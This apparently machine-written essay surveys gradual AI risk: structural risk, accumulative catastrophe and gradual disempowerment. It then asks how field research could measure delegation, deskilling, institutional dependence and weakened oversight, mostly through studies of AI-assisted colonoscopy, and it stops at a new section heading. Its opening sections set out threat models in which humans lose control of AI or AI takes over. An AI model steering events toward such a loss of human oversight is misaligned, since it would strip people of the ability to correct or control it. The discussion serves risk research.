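# Gradual AI risks and field research: what deployed systems can show about catastrophe

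## The claim that slow AI risks can be studied before a catastrophe

Researchers who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly have one of two routes in mind. The first is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human resistance or before humans notice. The second is a slow loss of control, in which people and institutions let AI systems make more of their decisions. They lose the skill to make those decisions themselves, come to depend on the systems and stop checking them, until they could no longer take back control even if they wanted to.

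No AI takeover has happened, so researchers have no case to observe and no survivors to interview. But a slow loss of control, if one is under way, should leave traces long before a catastrophe in places researchers can visit, such as hospital wards, welfare offices and software teams. This difference is the basis for the claim that researchers can study slow AI risks now, in ordinary use, and that people who already study technology in the workplace are the right ones to do it.

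A doctor who gets worse at spotting disease is a problem for her patients, but it takes a good deal of argument to show how declines like hers could lead to a civilisation losing control of its future. Most of that argument comes from political science, philosophy and AI safety research, and an early part of it criticised how people classify risks.

### Structural risk

Writers on AI policy used to sort risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step of a causal chain. They called for adding a structural perspective, which covers risks that arise from how AI changes incentives, institutions and dependencies rather than from a single accident or misuse.

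Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to widen the war. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, though historians still argue over how much they mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede. Their test for a structural cause is to imagine changing the behaviour of one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, and ask whether the danger goes away. If the danger stays roughly the same, the cause lies in the structure. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. One can add that a slope can be surveyed before it gives way, which is roughly what researchers hope to do with AI risks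 through field study.

Structures also affect how AI is designed and deployed. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car compare badly with competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but inspecting its software would not have revealed these causes.

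Structural risk need not be slow, though. Another of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is AI that lets one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines, which would give both a reason to strike first in a crisis. The pressure might build for years, but the war would still be abrupt. The concept describes a kind of cause and does not specify the outcome. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended that social scientists and historians, many of whom spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody wanted, examine these risks. With some exceptions, mainly in economics, social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI.

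### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines how structural risks could lead to existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, the more familiar of the two, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends or cripples civilisation. The stock example is a machine that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions, each survivable, build up and weaken the resilience of economies, political institutions and social trust until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

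The two hypotheses differ in mechanism as well as speed. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single misaligned system that reaches nearly every part of the world's infrastructure, and its effects run in one direction without natural checks. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each disturb a particular cluster of institutions. These disturbances amplify one another where the clusters connect, and the capacity for self-correction declines as they do.

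Kasirzadeh illustrates gradual AI risk with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "perfect storm MISTER" after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, a distrustful public resists efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The figures are hypothetical and are not forecasts.

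Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the cumulative effect of many small disruptions is too complex to track. She replies that the complexity is a reason to build monitoring that follows critical thresholds, compounding effects and early-warning signals. This is a fair case for a research programme but offers little reassurance, because she also grants that such monitoring needs significant development, that how to identify early-warning signals is an open question, and that other work must determine the values of the thresholds. She is more definite about who should do the monitoring. For decisive risk she proposes centralised control, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and for accumulative risk she proposes many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track systemic risk.

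### The gradual disempowerment argument

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation, until the loss cannot be undone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A version of the paper titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared at a machine-learning conference the same year. In their account, AI systems that follow their instructions are enough to cause this loss, without any scheming or a trigger such as a blackout.

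The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments roughly serve human interests, with many exceptions. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, restates the argument in six claims in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*. The profile mentions war and pollution among the exceptions, but also points to the growth in population, wealth and lifespan.

These systems serve people for two reasons. People control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems have also never been able to run without people, a safeguard that nobody designed and no constitution protects. Firms need staff who turn up, treasuries need taxpayers with incomes, and armies need soldiers who obey. Because these people can withhold what they provide, whoever is in charge has to keep them tolerably content.

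Once a firm or a ministry can get its labour and thinking from AI, it has less need for people's cooperation. Elections and consumer choice may continue, but they lose some of their force when people have nothing else to bargain with. AI can also make existing faults worse. An institution that pursues a poor proxy for human welfare does more damage when AI systems carry out the work than when human staff hesitate, object or stall.

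In the economy, people first lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. The state ends up with a bureaucracy that works well and does not need democratic participation. The cultural case is less obvious. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic review of the paper, argues that cultures have until now had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI makes human labour obsolete, that constraint on how cultures evolve disappears.

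Losses in these domains then reinforce one another, which could turn separate social problems into a catastrophe. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people vote and spend. People ordinarily use one system to repair another, as when voters have a government restrain an industry. That repair fails if the industry's wealth already steers the government and AI-made media already steer the voters.

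People might let this happen because of competition. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours sketches, a financial firm adopts AI traders that outperform its human ones, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Neither feels disempowered, because they are doing well, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, or officials find that they do not understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition also discourages oversight, which takes time that a competitor may not spend. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment" in human skill, in which people and organisations put less into abilities that they expect machines to supply.

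*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, allows that humans might permanently lose influence over where civilisation goes while remaining numerous and prosperous. It defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of influence together with the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. It rates present influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimates the chance of permanent loss separately. This separation is useful because field evidence can bear fairly directly on how much influence people have now, but much less directly on whether they could ever get it back.

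80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely such scenarios are, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates them "a lot less worrying" than AI that seeks power. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both leave out people who notice and resist. That objection is relevant to any inference from present losses to catastrophe. The two routes are also less separate than the classification suggests. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author said that a good part of their interest in the slow process came from the belief that it makes a takeover more likely.

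### Four processes a researcher could observe

"Disempowerment" and "loss of control" are too broad to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds the literature on loss of control "diverse and divided". Alongside the ideas of Kulveit's group, it includes three mechanisms from Bales: AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or simply play the key role in deciding the future. Field researchers need something narrower to study. Four processes recur in the arguments for slow catastrophe, and each is small enough to look for in one workplace.

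Delegation means letting a system make a decision, or prepare it so fully that the human only confirms it. The second case is harder to judge, because an organisation can still require a human signature when the human adds nothing to the decision. Usage logs can show how often the final decision departs from the system's recommendation, how long the person had the case open, and whether they looked at the underlying file. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because a caseworker who accepts 95 recommendations out of 100 may have stopped using her own judgement, or she may have a good system. To tell these apart, a researcher can record her judgement before she sees the recommendation, or compare her decisions with those the office made before it had the system. Kulveit's group faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate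 Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the group's research priorities, the first of which is to distinguish AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

Deskilling is a decline in what people can do without an AI system after they have worked with it. Researchers can measure it by testing people unaided before they start to use the system and again some months later, and by running the same tests on comparable people who never used it. The comparison group is needed because performance also falls when workloads rise or experienced staff leave. Trainees who learned the job with AI from the first day have no earlier skill to lose, so they should be compared with trainees who learned it without AI. Anticipatory disinvestment would show up in training budgets and in the number of people who choose to enter a profession.

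An organisation is institutionally dependent on a system if, were the system withdrawn, it could no longer perform a function, or could do so only with great difficulty or expense. This can happen even when individuals keep their skills. An office that has cut its caseworkers from fifty to ten and thrown away the forms would struggle to assess claims by hand, even if all ten remember how. The clearest evidence comes when a system becomes unavailable because of an outage, a ban or a supplier's decision. Researchers can then measure how long the organisation takes to resume work, how much work it leaves undone, and what the substitute costs. Until then, dependence is largely hidden. Researchers can count the staff trained in a fallback procedure, read the supplier's contract and ask managers how they would cope, but the managers may well be wrong.

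Human oversight is people's ability to notice, question, correct or stop what a system does, and their use of that ability. A reviewer may have the authority to halt a system but never use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of oversight, since few interventions could mean few errors or inattentive reviewers. The share of errors that reviewers catch is a better measure, but researchers can calculate it only if they know independently where the errors are, for example because they planted some. Interviews can show things that aren't in the logs, such as whether colleagues thank or resent the person who halts the system.

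The hypothesis of a slow risk concerns a trend, so testing it requires measuring these quantities repeatedly over years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes this point about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go undetected until humans have already ceded authority. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people or units over time, might detect the trend before the worst effects arrive. This is uncertain, because the same paper holds that even within the military, gradual loss of control still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it.

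### Sociotechnical field research

Sociotechnical field research studies a system where it is used, together with the people, rules and organisations around it. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) traces the word "sociotechnical" to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The mine's owner brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker considerably. Discontent and slowdowns among the miners cancelled out the gains, so the owner called in the Tavistock Institute, a newly founded group of social researchers.

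The researchers observed and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small stable teams had each worked their own tunnel and been paid by the weight of coal they dug, which gave them quick feedback, pride in the work and rival teams to beat. The machines needed many men at once. Management now measured their combined output, and the old team roles and the skills that went with them disappeared. The machines themselves had no technical fault. The Tavistock group concluded that the mine would recover only if its owner treated machinery and social organisation as one unit, a "socio-technical system".

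So this tradition has dealt from the beginning with deskilling and with technology that works to specification and still does harm. Later researchers applied the approach to software design, cybersecurity and the electrical grid, and historians used a version of it to explain why only some early bicycle designs survived. Policy documents on AI now use the word "sociotechnical" so loosely that it often means little more than "society matters too". Chen and Metcalf want to keep the narrower sense, an "empirical method to observe how technologies operate in a broader context", particularly after deployment. They accept that technical analysis is still needed for questions such as whether the code works.

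Data & Society, the research institute that published their explainer, works in this tradition, studying the social implications of automation and AI empirically. In a separate policy brief, Data & Society (2024) warned that AI governance without expertise on society may produce systems that work as intended technically but "fail" once deployed. The institute focuses mostly on present harms to workers and the public, and field researchers of this kind have generally not set out to study the end of human control.

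Field research yields several kinds of evidence from real use. Observation shows where people depart from the manual. Interviews give their reasons, though people don't reliably notice when their own skills decline. Administrative records and usage logs cover far more cases than any observer could watch, but only in the categories that somebody chose to record. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control exposes some people to a change and not others, so the two groups can be compared. Natural experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, but researchers have to wait for one to occur.

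The mining case is an imperfect match for gradual disempowerment, because the owner knew that something was wrong. The machines were underperforming and the men were unhappy. In the early stages of gradual disempowerment, the organisations that adopt AI succeed, so nobody asks sociologists to investigate. Researchers therefore have to study organisations that are pleased with their AI systems and look for losses that no one has reported.

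There is at least a good reason to study gradual AI risks in the field. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents and no single defining event. Much of the work of managing it would therefore concern how society adopts AI, which a laboratory test of one model before its release cannot cover.

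### The premises

Spelled out, the claim that field researchers can study slow AI risks before a catastrophe, and should, rests on four premises:

1. Delegation, deskilling, institutional dependence and weakened oversight occur now, where people use AI.
2. Researchers can measure these processes in use.
3. The processes are early stages of a route to catastrophe.
4. Field research studies them better, relative to its other uses, than it studies sudden takeover.

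Any of these could be false while the others hold. People might delegate a lot and keep their skills, or lose old skills and gain better ones. Measurement might succeed only for the parts that are easy to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that there had been limited empirical work on how AI use affects human empowerment, and it focused on one form of individual disempowerment because that form was tractable. That is a sensible way to begin, but Kulveit's argument is about economies and states, and combining good measurements of individuals may not produce a good measure for institutions. Deskilling might also be real and well measured without being a step towards catastrophe, as with the loss of mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator.

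The last premise is that field research has a comparative advantage in studying slow risks, meaning that using it for this takes less away from work on other questions than using any other method would. This can be true even if field research is not the best method for studying slow risks, and excellent field studies of deskilling would not establish the premise.

The six cases below test whether these processes occur and whether researchers can measure them. Five concern gradual loss in medicine, welfare administration, services that lost their AI system, software development and personal life. The sixth concerns a sudden risk, for comparison. The sections after the cases address whether such gradual losses lead towards catastrophe and whether field research has a comparative advantage in studying them.

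## Loss of skill: doctors who use AI to find polyps

Colonoscopy is a good place to start looking for deskilling because doctors repeat the same examination many times and clinics record what they find. An endoscopist, a doctor trained in the procedure, guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining for small growths called polyps while drawing the camera back. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can remove them during the examination. Small or flat polyps are easy to miss, so manufacturers sell AI systems that analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist still decides what is in the box but has handed part of the search to the AI.

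### The adenoma detection rate

The usual measure of how well an endoscopist searches is her adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. If she finds adenomas in 56 of 200 patients, her rate is 28%, regardless of how many she finds in each of those patients.

In everyday work nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has, so clinics can't count the ones a doctor missed. Instead, they compare how often doctors find them. If two doctors see similar patients, and one finds adenomas in 30% of them and the other in 20%, the second is probably missing some. Clinics can also compare one doctor's rates at two different times, but only if her patients stay similar. Much of the argument over AI and deskilling is about whether the patients stayed similar.

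Patients whose endoscopists have higher detection rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer after the examination, or to die of it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) suggest that this is because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel. They warn that AI could weaken this connection. If AI mostly helps doctors notice tiny growths already in view, a doctor's rate can go up without her inspecting the bowel more carefully.

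In randomised trials, detection rates usually rise when doctors use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without. Results from ordinary clinics are weaker. Zhou's own unit tried a system for three months, found no significant difference (40.1% with it, 41.8% without) and stopped using it.

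None of these comparisons shows what happens to a doctor who has got used to AI and then has to work without it.

### A fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) was, as far as the researchers knew, the first study to examine this in practice. They used records from four Polish clinics in a larger trial of AI. The clinics installed a detection system in November and December 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time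 to get used to the system.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

Budzyń and colleagues also express the change as an odds ratio. Before AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 patients and none in 569, so the odds of finding one were 226/569, or about 0.40. Afterwards they found one in 145 patients and none in 503, for odds of about 0.29. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors gives a ratio of 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The whole interval lies below 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

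Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. If the doctors did get worse, they may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths, but the sample had too few advanced adenomas to be very confident of that.

The study's weakness is its before-and-after design. All four clinics introduced AI within three weeks of each other, and the researchers had no clinic without AI to compare them with over the same months. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up appointments that the clinics filled with patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis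 rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

The new patients were somewhat different. The share of men in the unassisted group rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Budzyń and colleagues point out that men have more adenomas than women, so the first change should have raised the detection rate. But younger patients have far fewer adenomas than older ones. In this study, doctors found them in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of those under 60. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60, which treats a 61-year-old like an 85-year-old. They also had no record of why more than a third of patients were referred. Zhou, who appraised the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks the adjustment probably left some of the difference between the two groups of patients.

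Regression to the mean might also explain part of the fall. An unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nothing else changes. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points, while the two clinics that started just above 20% fell by much less. Budzyń and colleagues concede that this pattern could be regression. But regression probably isn't the whole explanation, because on its own it should have raised the rates at the two low clinics, and those rates fell too.

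Still, the fall was very uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate after AI was introduced would have been about 26%. The finding therefore depends largely on five of the 19 doctors, and most of the doctors did too few examinations to say much about individuals.

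On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That is higher than the 22.4% they found without AI in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. If AI adds several points, as it did in the trials, and nothing else had changed, the rate on AI days should have been above 30%. Either the doctors had become less thorough on all days, or the patients who came in that winter had fewer adenomas. A change in patients is a serious alternative explanation to deskilling because it would lower the rate both with and without AI.

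Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first reading. They also suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the unassisted group have often used AI and may have got worse as a result. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking each trial to see whether those doctors had used it.

### No clear loss in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and spread patients evenly between the rooms, so the doctors worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the AI rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

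To look for a trend, the researchers kept a running score of each group's results in the rooms without AI. The score moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when she does not, so even a small lasting change in performance shows up as a slope. Over the three years, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better at working without AI, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract of the same study, gives overall detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

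This is a much longer period than the Polish three months, but the length causes a problem of its own. Doctors can improve over three years through ordinary experience, and the hospital had no comparison group that never used AI. A loss caused by AI could be hidden under a gain from practice. It was also a single hospital, and the researchers left out examinations by novices. People who had developed the AI system were among the authors, as *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise approving editorial, acknowledges. (The editorial is wrong about the Polish study, where it places the loss especially among less experienced endoscopists. That study had none.)

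Henry and East also noticed that doctors in the Japanese study found more of the dangerous lesions in the rooms without AI, including invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, a size at which AI is unlikely to make a difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. That is plausible, but it weakens the whole study, because the comparison depends on the patients having been well matched. The team also accepts that AI's direct effects are hard to separate from what the doctors had learned from it, because they moved between the two kinds of room throughout.

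The study with the most informative design is Norwegian, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Endoscopy*, 2026). Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics all worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The aim was at least 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each phase, and the final count was 5,013. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

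The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry already collects this figure, and unlike a count of adenomas, it doesn't need laboratory confirmation. The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

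Pedersen and colleagues accurately conclude that they observed no deskilling, but failing to find a loss is different from showing that there was none. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The baseline of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives odds of 0.300, or about 23%. The Norwegian data are therefore compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%, which is close to what happened in Poland, and equally compatible with a rise to 31%.

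The same arithmetic for each group gives these ranges:

| Doctors | Rate before AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Implied later rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, all experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 17% to 26% |
| Norwegian, experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 23% to 31% |
| Norwegian, less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) | 27% to 39% |

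The first two ranges overlap between 23% and 26%. A true loss of two to five percentage points among experienced doctors would fit both studies, and would matter to patients. The conversion is approximate because the odds ratios come from models that adjust for differences between doctors, and because the two studies counted different things. A doctor who began to overlook only the smallest adenomas would have a lower detection rate in the Polish study, but perhaps not in the Norwegian one, which did not count polyps under 5 mm.

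The Norwegian study was not really designed to detect a loss of skill. Its planners chose the number of examinations expecting AI to raise detection by five points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and one of them did only 14.

Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo is an author of the Polish and Norwegian papers and of the Japanese conference abstract, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

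### Lost skill or lowered attention

The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured doctors at different times. Researchers measured the Polish doctors on days when AI was off, but these doctors had used it recently and would soon have it back. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the time researchers tested them again. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill might therefore be real but temporary, lasting as long as doctors keep using AI and fading once they stop.

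"Deskilling" may be the wrong word for a fall in a doctor's detection rate, which records what she found rather than what she could find if she tried. The rate can fall because she no longer recognises a flat adenoma when she sees one, or because she has got used to AI assistance and looks less carefully.

Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is mostly about attention. They think that doctors who lean on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. The two experiments they cite also concern attention, and neither showed that anyone had lost an ability. In one, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

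Another of their arguments supports the same conclusion, perhaps unintentionally. To defend the before-and-after comparison, they say that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. That is reasonable, but it applies to losing skill as well as gaining it. Three months of intermittent AI use is a short time to unlearn something a person has done for 28 years, but attention can change within days.

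van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study that shares its title, offer a more generous interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and put their effort elsewhere. An endoscopist with AI might spend less time scanning each frame and more time making sure that she has exposed the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter printed beside van de Sande and colleagues' own, are more worried. They think doctors start looking for the AI's markings instead of for polyps, and that trainees may never learn to search properly.

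In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also compared the effect to the decline in airline pilots' manual flying skills.

Once the AI is removed, lowered attention should recover quickly, but a lost skill should return only with practice. The Norwegian result fits lowered attention, but it also fits no effect at all. The study included no unassisted examinations in the middle phase, so it cannot show whether detection without AI had dipped while the doctors were using it. A better study would randomly assign doctors to start using AI at different times and measure their unassisted work both during the AI period and after it. It would also need to record how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which the Polish study could not do. It could also test doctors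 on recorded videos in which the position of every polyp is known, with some reward for finding them all. Doctors who did as well as before on the videos but worse in the clinic would still have the skill.

A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whether the doctor has lost skill or merely stopped concentrating, but the difference matters considerably to the gradual disempowerment argument, which is about losses that people cannot undo. A clinic can probably fix poor concentration with a rule or by switching the AI off for a while. Doctors who have lost the skill need retraining by someone who still has it. Registry data alone won't show which has happened, however large the registry. Researchers would also have to watch doctors at work and ask them how they search.

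### Experiments outside medicine

Experiments outside medicine can randomly assign people to use AI or not, which removes most of the doubts that arise when the patients change. But these experiments are short and artificial.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had a chatbot already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The chatbot was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. The AI group skipped 20% of them and the control group 11%. Since wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treat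 skipping as a sign that someone has given up.

Liu and colleagues report a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The final analysis kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group.

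The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%. The effect fell from 0.45 to 0.20 in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores), and researchers usually call an effect of that size small. The difference in skipping, 10% versus 7%, was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, and the researchers report the same overall pattern.

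How people used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison isn't randomised. The people who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start, although their scores on the preliminary test were similar.

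People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the drop that Liu and colleagues observed must come from either reduced effort or the lack of the practice that the control group had just had. This makes the attention explanation of the Polish result more believable, because it shows that unaided performance can drop quickly without any loss of skill. It doesn't show that the same thing happened to the doctors, who were treating patients and so had more reason to make an effort than participants who were paid a few dollars whether or not their answers were right.

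The other experiment, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), studied software engineers learning something new. Shen and Tamkin did the study for Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding assistants and so had no obvious interest in the result. According to Anthropic's account, the 52 participants were mostly junior, had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, and did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. After a warm-up, they built two features with Trio, some participants using an AI assistant and others not, and then took a quiz.

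The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67% (Cohen's d = 0.74). The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower, though InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reported it as "17% lower". Shen and Tamkin found that the AI group was weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and that the AI saved no significant amount of time on average. Here too, scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, and those who had it write the code scored below 40%. These subgroups must have been small, since the study had only 52 people.

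These engineers failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. In the long run this may matter more than losing skills, because it leaves people with nothing to fall back on when the AI is unavailable. Shen and Tamkin raise the concern because people need such skills to supervise AI, for instance when they review code that an AI agent has written.

The evidence on medical trainees is thin but more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists, some trained with AI and others conventionally, and found that those trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. The less experienced Norwegian doctors lost part of their improvement when they no longer had the AI, but did not end up worse than they began. One possible reason for the contrast with the engineers is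 that a coding assistant can do the whole exercise, while polyp detection software only shows doctors where to look. They still have to move the camera, clean the bowel wall and judge what they see. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested in colonoscopy.

Sánchez classes the evidence for lost skill among doctors as a signal, the review's grade for findings from single studies or from designs open to confounding. That seems about right, because the Polish and Norwegian data are both compatible with a modest loss, but nobody has yet shown that it is a loss of skill.

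There is usually much less evidence for other occupations. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that AI companies' large datasets show which tasks people use AI for, but not whether those people could still do the tasks alone. Existing measurement therefore cannot determine whether AI erodes skill formation across a population. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do unaided, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

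Endoscopy clinics could collect some of the missing evidence without a research programme. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track each doctor's performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular periods of work with the system off. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* also covers how doctors should maintain their competence as well as acquire it. These measures are meant to protect patients, but a hospital that kept the two figures separately for several years would also have the repeated measurements of unaided work that researchers now lack.

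## Delegated decisions: child-protection screening and welfare debts

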